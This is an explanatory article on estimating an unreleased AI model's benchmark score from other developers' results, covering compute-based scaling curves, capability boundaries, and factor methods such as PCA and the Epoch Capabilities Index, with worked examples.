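# Predicting one AI model family's benchmark scores from other families' results

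## What is being estimated, and what may be known about the untested model

Cross-family benchmark prediction uses statistical methods to estimate how an AI model would score on a test it has not taken, from the results of other developers' models. For example, suppose an independent laboratory has tested developer A's released language model on a skill that matters for public safety, such as finding flaws in software. Developer B then announces a rival model. Nobody has published a result for it on that test, and a regulator wants to know what it would probably score. Besides A's score, the regulator needs some fact about B's model and a rule, learned from many other models, that turns the fact into a score. How good the estimate can be depends largely on which fact the regulator has.

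### The score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, answers about 70% of them correctly, for a score of 0.70.

The same model can get different scores on the same questions, because the result also depends on the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget the tester uses to run the model. Much of the research on prediction uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Every model on it answers the same questions in the same order, which makes the scores comparable (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*). Such comparable scores are rarely available for closed models. For *Observational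 Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had to take most of their scores for closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, from the developers' own papers and documentation.

An estimate of "B's score" means little until the official has named the version of the model as well as the harness. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text and then put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, among other things. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar training compute. The base models scored close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and instruction following.

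### Families, compute and curves

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, data and training recipe. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) uses a strict definition, in which members differ only in their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) they were trained on. Llama-2, for example, has members with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. Where a family ends is partly the researcher's choice. Cai and colleagues put Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version in separate families because the effect of the extra training is hard to predict. The data in *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) contain 30 families if base and instruction-tuned models are grouped together, and 53 if they are not.

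Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, it is about 6 × parameters × tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the factor of 6. Each parameter takes about 2 operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about 4 more when the training procedure works backwards through the model to correct it. For Llama-2-7B this gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. An official may well have this figure when little else is available. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European Commission chose compute as a criterion in its guidelines partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

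A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that relates performance to size, data or compute. It is an empirical regularity and nothing guarantees that it will continue. The classical versions predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text:

loss ≈ E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (tokens)^β

Here E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other four constants determine how fast the loss falls towards E as parameters and text are added.

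Benchmark scores need a curve rather than a straight line because they cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. The usual choice is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its inverse, the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), converts a score p into a number with no upper or lower limit, which a straight line can describe. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a score of 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2. Adding 1 to each logit raises the first score to 0.73 but the second only to 0.96. The same increase in underlying ability therefore raises a score near the middle of the scale more than one near the top.

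Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing, since a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. Maia Polo and colleagues write the expected score as γ + (1 − γ)σ(x), where γ is the guessing rate. With γ at 0.25, an x of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.625 rather than 0.5.

### Why one family's curve need not fit another

Within a single family, the scaling law for a benchmark is then a straight line in logits:

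logit(score) ≈ intercept + slope × log(training compute)

Ruan and colleagues give each family its own intercept and slope. The intercept reflects how much ability the family gets from a given amount of compute, and the slope reflects how much ability it gains as compute increases. Both depend on factors the compute figure leaves out, such as data quality and architectural details.

The table of models that they compiled allows a small worked example on MMLU. It includes four models of Meta's first Llama family and seven of Qwen1.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An ordinary least-squares line through the Llama models rises by about 0.98 logits for every tenfold increase in compute, and the line through the Qwen1.5 models by about 0.75. At 5 × 10²² FLOP the Llama line stands at 40% and the Qwen1.5 line at 54%. At ten times that compute they stand at 64% and 71%. The two families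 therefore differ in level, and the difference itself changes with scale. (These lines ignore the guessing rate. Allowing for it makes both steeper and keeps their order.)

Researchers disagree on how much of this freedom a model of the data should allow. Maia Polo and colleagues let only the intercept vary and assume that all families gain equally from more parameters and more tokens, which they treat as two separate inputs. Some of the contrast between Llama and Qwen1.5 could fit that view, because neither developer trained all its models on the same amount of text. Meta, for example, used 1 trillion tokens for its two smaller Llama models and 1.4 trillion for the two larger ones. If families differ only in their intercepts, one scored model is enough to place the whole family's curve. More are needed if the slopes differ too, and Ruan and colleagues note that researchers often have only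 three to five models per family to fit.

Choshen and colleagues studied the same question for loss across more than 40 model families. They found that all five constants of the classical formula often differ greatly between families, but that constants borrowed from other families sometimes work surprisingly well if at least one model from the new family is available to calibrate them.

### Four states of knowledge

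The official's options for developer B's model depend on which of four situations apply. The situations can overlap, and an official with two kinds of evidence should use both.

In the first case, the official knows only B's training compute, not how efficiently B used it, and that efficiency can matter a great deal. Three models in the table of Ruan and colleagues have nearly the same compute, between 5.1 and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but CodeLlama-34B scores 55% on MMLU, Llama-65B 64%, and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, 76%. CodeLlama is a special case because Meta gave it extra training on computer code, but the other two are both general models and their scores still differ by 12 points.

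Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute quite often score lower than those with less, but that the upper limit of post-trained models' scores follows compute much more regularly. They therefore estimated the score that 98% of models at a given compute do not exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 0.56 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.54 on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The official can use such an estimate to judge how high B's model might plausibly score, but not what it is likely to score. The researchers point out that a new family with a better recipe could exceed it. Compute also describes a model less completely than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and the product of parameters and training tokens counts neither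 properly.

In the second situation, B's model has scores on other benchmarks. This is often the most realistic situation for closed models, because their developers tend to publish some results but keep parameters and data private. The model's scores already reflect how well B used its compute, so the official no longer has to guess at that. Ruan and colleagues estimated GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks this way, using an observational scaling law, which replaces compute with abilities inferred from other benchmarks. However, the missing test may not draw on the same abilities as the known ones. A model can be strong at general knowledge but weak at the skill that worries the regulator. The known scores may also come from different harnesses, and the developer has chosen which scores to publish.

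In the third situation, smaller siblings of B's model have taken the test. Their results show how the family does on the skill in question, but the official has to extrapolate from them to the larger model. The size of that step makes a large difference to the error. Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, using smaller members of its family and constants borrowed from elsewhere. The error was 37% when they predicted from a model of 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion, and 15% from 30 billion. In the OLMo family, where the step was only from 1 to 7 billion parameters, the error was under 1%. These are errors in loss and do not translate directly into benchmark points.

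On hard tests, the small siblings may all score zero, which gives no indication of the size at which the family will begin to succeed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by running the models at eleven levels of hinting and fitting one law to compute and hints together, then using that law to predict how the largest members do with no hints. This method requires access to the siblings and assumes that the larger model was trained in the same way as they were. A developer can sell a small and a large model under one brand name even if their training differed.

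In the last and least informative situation, the official knows only who built the model and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have commercial reasons to keep technical information private, so this will not be rare in the first days after an announcement. The official can then use only the developer's earlier models and the general pace of improvement. The date gives some information. Zhang and colleagues fitted their upper edge to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. In mathematics, the later models exceeded it more often than they should have, even at equal compute, but on four of the six benchmarks the edge hardly moved. The official also cannot use the date to tell a developer's largest model from a small, cheap one released in the same week.

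### Three prediction questions

Studies that report success at "predicting benchmark performance" have often predicted different things. Some predict how a larger or later model will score on a benchmark when other members of its family already have scores on it. Others fill in a missing score for a model that has results on other benchmarks. The official may need to predict the score of a model from a family with no results on any benchmark. An official who knows only B's compute, or only its name and date, is in this position.

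A line through the three smaller Llama models predicts that Llama-65B will score 67% on MMLU, 3 points above its actual score of 64%. A line through all four Llama models predicts the scores of Qwen1.5 models of comparable compute much less accurately.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score expected from the Llama line | Actual MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 42% | 57% |
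| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 60% | 69% |

The errors are 15, 9 and 9 points, and correcting for guessing changes each by less than 2 points. Two families and one benchmark are too few to establish how large such errors usually are, but they do show that a good fit within one family is no evidence that the fit will hold for the next.

Both of the easier questions provide information about how efficient the family is, either through a scored sibling or through the target model's own scores on other tests. A method that relies heavily on this information can perform very well on them, but it will not have that information when the family is new. Success at either question therefore does not show that a method can handle an unseen family.

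Papers do not always make clear whether the data already include a model from the family under test. The full title of *Sloth* refers to prediction "across families", and the method learns from many families at once, but in its main experiments the data include the smallest model of the family under test. Maia Polo and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it mostly needs at least one model from the family of interest. An earlier approach by Owen fits one relation to all families and uses no family information when it predicts, which they judge makes it less accurate but more widely applicable. Prediction without any model from the family may still be feasible, since on some benchmarks their own method did nearly as well when they forced all families to share one intercept.

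*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a neural network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points and that works on families absent from its training data. However, its inputs include the target model's losses on individual tokens and its accuracy at earlier points in training. To use it on a new family, developer B, or a tester with access to B's training checkpoints, must therefore have already measured the target model many times.

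## Estimating a score from training compute alone

When the official knows nothing about developer B's model except how much compute went into training it, the estimate has to come from a curve based on other developers' models. The standard curve is the pooled regression:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is the training compute in FLOP, σ is the sigmoid and g is the guessing rate. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b is the number of logits that a tenfold increase in compute adds. All families share both constants. The formula contains nothing about the developer, so it works even for a family with no scores on any benchmark. The drawback is that two models with the same C get the same estimate, even if their developers trained them very differently.

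### How one curve came to serve all families

Ruan and colleagues trace the formula to scaling laws for single families, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls linearly with the logarithm of compute. Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), and David Owen, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), tried both straight lines and S-shaped curves for benchmark scores. Owen fitted his curves to public models from many families at once, although the families might have differed in how well they used their compute.

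According to Maia Polo and colleagues, Owen's best versions use the same a and b for every family, and either set g to 0 or replace it with a similar constant. The later versions give each family its own intercept, or its own intercept and slope, which often reduces the error once a sibling has been scored. Without a scored sibling, the official can't estimate a separate intercept and has to use a shared one.

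### A worked fit

To fit the curve, a researcher needs the training compute of many models and their scores on the same test, preferably run with the same harness. The researcher then chooses the constants that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. The fitted formula predicts a new model's score from its training compute alone.

The table compiled by Ruan and colleagues is large enough to try this on MMLU. Take 20 general-purpose models from ten families, including Llama, Falcon, Gemma and Yi, each with at least 4 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Leave out everything from Alibaba, so that its Qwen1.5 models can play the part of the unknown rival. With g set to 0 for simplicity, an ordinary least-squares fit gives

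logit(score) ≈ −0.30 + 1.0 × log₁₀(C / 10²³)

The expected score is therefore 43% at 10²³ FLOP and 67% at 10²⁴. Compute accounts for 64% of the variation in the logits of these 20 models. The typical residual is 0.48 logits, or about 12 percentage points for a model scoring near 50%.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score expected from the pooled line | Actual MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 37% | 57% |
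| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 48% | 62% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 56% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 69% | 77% |

The line underestimates all five models, by 20 points for the smallest and 8 for the largest. For the three smallest, its errors are larger than those of the line through the Llama models alone, which missed by 15, 9 and 9 points. Adding families makes an estimate more accurate only if they resemble the target family, and some in this pool do not. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, scores 31% after training with 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more compute than was used for Qwen1.5-14B.

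Part of the problem is that the models differ in age. Several of the weakest in the pool date from 2022, while Qwen1.5 came out in 2024. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) adjusts for this by adding release period and developer to the regression, using MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With these adjustments, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 logits. A developer in the earliest period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match scores from the latest period, which amounts to 0.69 logits at that slope. A curve fitted only to the early models would therefore predict 50% for a model from the latest period that actually scored 67%.

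Across all 809 models in their paper, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and among the major developers' models it explained 45%. They also attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which can make compute look like a better predictor than it is. That figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models, whose compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and does not measure how accurately anyone could predict an unseen model's score.

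### What an efficient family does to the estimate

Suppose that b is 1.4 on some benchmark and that the pooled curve predicts 50% for B's model. Suppose also that B's family uses compute five times as efficiently as the pool, so the model performs as if C were five times larger. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so the model's logit is 1.4 × 0.70 = 0.98 higher than predicted. Its score is therefore σ(0.98), or about 73%, and the official's estimate is 23 points too low.

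The error depends on the slope and the position along the curve. At the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found, the same family would score 63%. If b is 1.4 and the pool predicts 10%, the family scores 23%, which is a smaller gain in points but more than double the prediction. The steeper a benchmark's curve, the larger the official's error from not knowing the family's efficiency, even though a steep curve also makes compute look like a strong predictor.

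Developers' compute efficiency can differ by more than a factor of five. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer. After allowing for release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At their slope, a 41-fold difference corresponds to about 1.3 logits, which is the difference between scores of 35% and 65%.

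### Compute against scores on other tests

Ruan and colleagues tested how well training compute predicts the scores of stronger models from those of weaker ones. They fitted their curves to 47 base models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier research had reported sudden jumps in ability. For simple arithmetic, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models could already do it almost perfectly.

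On these tasks, training compute predicted the held-out models' scores much less accurately than capability factors, which are a few underlying abilities inferred from a model's scores on other benchmarks. Compute also fitted the weaker models less well, and parameter count alone did even worse. When the researchers changed the cutoff between weaker and stronger models, the factors still had much lower overall error than the compute measures in seven of eight setups.

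Ruan and colleagues suggest that compute did worse because model families differ in how much they gain from each FLOP. In their table, Microsoft's Phi-2 and the open research model Pythia-12B both used about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, but Phi-2 scores 58% on MMLU and Pythia-12B scores 26%, roughly what guessing would give. Phi-2 was trained partly on text written by other models, and its FLOP count excludes the compute used to generate that text.

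Training compute predicted scores reasonably well in one case, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers think that averaging over so many tasks may have cancelled out some of the noise. If they are right, compute should predict broad composite scores better than scores on a single narrow skill, which would make it less useful to a regulator concerned with one specific danger. Even on BIG-Bench Hard, the compute curve did not fit Phi's scores.

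The capability factors had an advantage in this comparison because they come from the target model's own results on other tests. The comparison shows how much those results help when they are available, but an official who has only B's compute cannot use the factors.

### The ceiling for a given amount of compute

For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which they call the capability boundary, to estimate the score that 98% of models at a given compute should not exceed. They counted only the compute used to pre-train the base model, so all models fine-tuned from the same base have the same compute, C.

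The researchers fitted the curve with quantile regression, which penalises errors above and below the curve differently. Ordinary least squares penalises them equally, so its curve runs near the middle of the data. At the 98% level, a model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total penalty and a model one point below adds only 0.02, so the curve lies near the upper edge of the data. They smoothed the penalty slightly for errors near zero to make the calculation stable.

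If the researchers had drawn a curve through the best model at each level of compute, a single outlier would have determined its position. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model from the same base scored 36%. The first model may have been trained on the test itself, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

Most of the data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the researchers evaluated about 2,400 more open models themselves. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025, and checked each period's curve against the next period's models. On average, the share of later models under the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

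An error of 2.2 points is large for a curve that is supposed to leave only 2% of models above it. If the whole error came from too many models above the curve, about 4% would exceed it, twice as many as intended. The curve is modestly better than a flat line.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Movement in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 82.8% | Rose at first |
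| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 42.4% | Little |

They also estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures hold the number of parameters fixed but not compute, so some of the rise may come from training on more text. Even so, an official who uses a year-old boundary for mathematics could be badly wrong. Old curves are probably least reliable for skills that developers are working hard to improve, as they have with mathematics.

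The boundary was more reliable when the researchers applied it to their own additional models, which ran to March 2026 and included new families. It still lay above the best scores on every benchmark except mathematics. This result is more encouraging for a regulator than the leaderboard test, because many of the later models in that test were new versions of familiar ones. In the last period, for example, 382 models were derived from two base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

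Zhang and colleagues' tests between periods do not show how well the curve predicts scores for models larger than any in the data, because they used only the range of compute that both periods covered. Among closed frontier models, scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the science test, but the researchers saw no gain from more compute on MATH Level 5 or a set of mock competition problems.

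Even with a boundary of 56% on MMLU-Pro, most models at that compute could score 30%, so an official who took the boundary as a best guess would usually guess too high. If the score that would alarm the regulator is well above the boundary, B's model would have to be exceptional to reach it. But the official should not read the 98% as the probability that B's model will stay below the curve, because that percentage describes open models of very uneven quality, and the flagship of a rich and skilled developer is not a random member of that group.

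### What the compute figure leaves out

All these methods assume that training compute, C, measures the effort behind a model. Even for a dense model with ordinary training, the usual approximation of C ignores the fact that compute per token grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. *ScAn-Bench* gives a fuller formula that includes this. Four developments have made C less informative.

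In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Ruan and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their compute figures because they judged it to be usually a small part of the total, but post-training has since become more important. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that success rates follow a separate S-shaped curve in reinforcement-learning compute, with its own ceiling and efficiency. Adding this compute to C would therefore not fix the estimate, since two models with the same total could perform differently if their developers divided it differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

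A model can also score higher by using more compute at the time of use, either by working longer or by trying more often, and this does not change its training compute, C. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A curve based on single attempts will therefore give far too low a prediction for a test that allows ten.

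A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those active parameters count toward C. Using the total instead overstates C, by a factor of eight if one parameter in eight is active. Even the correct C doesn't reflect the idle parameters, which still add to what the model can store. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, treats sparser designs as having more effective compute for the same number of FLOP. If so, a curve fitted to dense models would tend to underestimate the scores of sparse models.

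In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model benefits from the larger one's training, but its own training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Mertens and colleagues list such "teacher models" among the possible reasons some developers seem so efficient.

Most of these omissions lead to underestimates. Predictions based on older, dense models that answered each question once will tend to be too low for a newer model with heavy reinforcement learning, a larger teacher model or more time to think. In a dangerous-capability test, underestimating a score is worse than overestimating it.

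### What is known about the models of 2026

A reliable figure for training compute may not be available, even for an open model. Ruan and colleagues' table gives no compute figure for the open models Mistral-7B and Mixtral because it has no count of their training tokens. For closed models, outsiders usually have to estimate both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, or estimate compute from the hardware used.

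The main public source of training compute estimates is the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The first model in the database with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch projects that about 30 models will exceed that level by the start of 2027. These counts include only publicly announced, notable models whose compute Epoch can estimate. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, charts the same database up to August 2026 and warns that the figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may be revised.

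*My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, estimates a training compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP for two of the largest models of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, these would perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second in the assumed low-precision arithmetic. Three months of training at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Neither the power nor the duration comes from the companies. Two months at 30% would give half as much compute. If scores rise by 1.4 logits per tenfold increase in compute, that would lower a predicted score of 50% to 40%.

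Better data on hardware will only partly narrow such guesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers, but each estimate combines the capacity used for research, training and serving customers. An official would still have to guess what share went into one model.

The official also cannot assume that a new model continues its developer's trend. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 did not use the 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training needed to continue that pattern. The article also quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

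Even with an exact compute figure, the official would be extrapolating far beyond the data. The largest model in the worked fit, Llama-3-70B, used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 160 times as much. The fitted line predicts that such a model would score 98% on MMLU, so close to the maximum that a large error about its efficiency would barely change the prediction. On a harder test, where the expected score is nearer the middle of the range, the same error could change the prediction by 20 points or more. A rough compute figure may be enough to tell whether a model has crossed a legal threshold, but predicting a score also requires some evidence of how efficiently the developer used the compute.

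## Reducing many benchmarks to a few capability factors

A model's scores on other benchmarks provide evidence of efficiency that a compute figure does not. An official might find twenty such scores for developer B's model, but they would provide much less evidence than twenty independent scores, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. Researchers therefore compress such scores into a few capability factors. A benchmark's loading on a factor is how strongly its score depends on that factor.

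If there is only one factor, a single number sums up B's model, and results on any benchmark help the official estimate the missing score. If there are several, the official needs results on benchmarks that depend on the same factors as the missing test.

### Principal component analysis on a small table

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the columns of a table with a smaller number of weighted sums. Suppose that three invented models have taken three invented tests:

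| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 42% | 16% | 44% |
| Y | 56% | 48% | 42% |
| Z | 82% | 56% | 64% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The researcher first subtracts each test's average score, so only the differences between models remain. Model X's scores become −18, −24 and −6, Y's become −4, +8 and −8, and Z's become +22, +16 and +14. If scores vary much more on one test than on the others, the researcher may also divide each test's scores by their standard deviation.

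The next step is to choose one weight per test so that the weighted sums differ as much as possible between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce larger differences. For this table the best weights are 2/3 for knowledge, 2/3 for mathematics and 1/3 for coding. Model X's sum is (−18 × 2/3) + (−24 × 2/3) + (−6 × 1/3) = −30. Y's sum is 0 and Z's is +30. These sums are the models' scores on the first principal component.

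The squares of the nine differences from average add up to 2,016, and the squares of the three component scores add up to 1,800. The first component therefore accounts for 89% of the variance. Multiplying a model's component score by the weights and adding the averages approximates its original scores. For Z the result is 80%, 60% and 60%, close to the actual scores. For Y the result is the three averages, although Y scored 8 points above average in mathematics and 8 points below average in coding.

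A second component accounts for the remaining variance. Its weights are 1/3, −2/3 and 2/3, so it mainly contrasts coding with mathematics. Y scores −12 on it, and X and Z both score +6. Together the two components reproduce the table exactly, because three models can differ from their average in at most two independent ways. With only three models, the first component would explain at least half of the variance even if the scores were random, so a high percentage means little unless the table contains many models.

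Ruan and colleagues applied PCA to the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first component, which the researchers call general capability, is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, gave similar results.

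Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for more than 90% of the component's variation. The component score already includes a family's efficiency, so it can serve as a common scale for all families. Anyone with the component's weights can calculate the score from a model's benchmark results alone.

### Linking models that took different tests

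Less than 1% of the scores in that table were missing. Tables of closed frontier models have far more gaps, because developers publish different selections of results and stop reporting old benchmarks once their models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a statistical model that copes with such gaps. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single capability score. The formula is

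score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Ho and colleagues use a formula that gives each AI model one capability value and each benchmark one difficulty value and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

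The fit can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models link them through shared benchmarks. Suppose model P was tested only on an easy benchmark, model R only on a hard one, and model Q on both, and suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 2.

- P scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
- Q scores 88% on the easy test, a logit of 2. Dividing by the slope puts Q 1 unit above P.
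- Q scores 27% on the hard test, a logit of −1, so the hard test's difficulty is half a unit above Q.
- R scores 50% on the hard test, so R is 1.5 units above P.

The formula then predicts that R would score 95% on the easy test and that P would score 5% on the hard one. The whole comparison depends on Q, so if Q's developer had trained it on the easy test, its 88% would be too high and R would appear further above P than it is. Real data usually contain many connecting models like Q, but sometimes fewer than you would expect from the totals. Cai and colleagues combined 168 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard with 215 from the second, but only 98 models appear in both.

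Scores alone don't determine a unique capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore have to choose an origin and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

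Epoch AI rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the scale has no maximum. Because Epoch fits all the data together, a model's ECI can change when results for other models are added, so an official who relies on an ECI value should record when it was published.

Estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. If it does, the formula will predict scores that are too low for the next, stronger models.

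### How many factors there are

The ECI assumes one factor, and some earlier work supports this. An analysis by Ilić, cited by Ruan and colleagues, attributed 85% of performance on two public leaderboards to a single factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) expected to find a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, similar to what psychologists find in people. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The data supported a general factor but only one narrower factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing.

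In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors of more similar size, which they interpret as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Cai and colleagues use four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense, and logical and linguistic reasoning. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found five factors within a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

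| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | Standard public benchmarks | One component with nearly 80% of the variance, three with about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor with about 66% of the variance, plus one narrower factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Cai and colleagues | 285 | Both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard | Four skills |
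| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard | Five factors |

The results conflict less than they appear to. PCA makes the first component explain as much of the variance as possible. Burnell and colleagues instead used factor analysis and rotated the factors so that each test depends mainly on one of them, which spreads the variance more evenly. Their comprehension and reasoning factors still had a correlation of 0.51, so a general factor could underlie both. Their sample was also very small for factor analysis, and their solution scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, for which researchers usually expect at least 0.90.

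PCA and factor analysis also treat errors differently. PCA builds its components from all the differences between models' scores, even those caused by a badly worded question. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term and builds the factors only from the variation that benchmarks share. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis for this reason and describes the analogy with human ability tests as mathematical rather than cognitive.

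The scale of the scores can change how the shared variance is divided among factors. When Kearns fitted five factors to raw scores, the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. When the same models' scores on the same tests were converted to logits, with an allowance for guessing, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

The choice of models matters because some kinds of training raise one ability and lower another. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, instruction tuning correlated at +0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with language modelling. A study of base models alone, like the main analysis by Ruan and colleagues, cannot detect this contrast. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since an analysis cannot find a factor for instruction following if none of the tests measure it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*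 (2025) found an interpretable structure in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, but attempts to improve the fit for the first version often failed to reach a solution.

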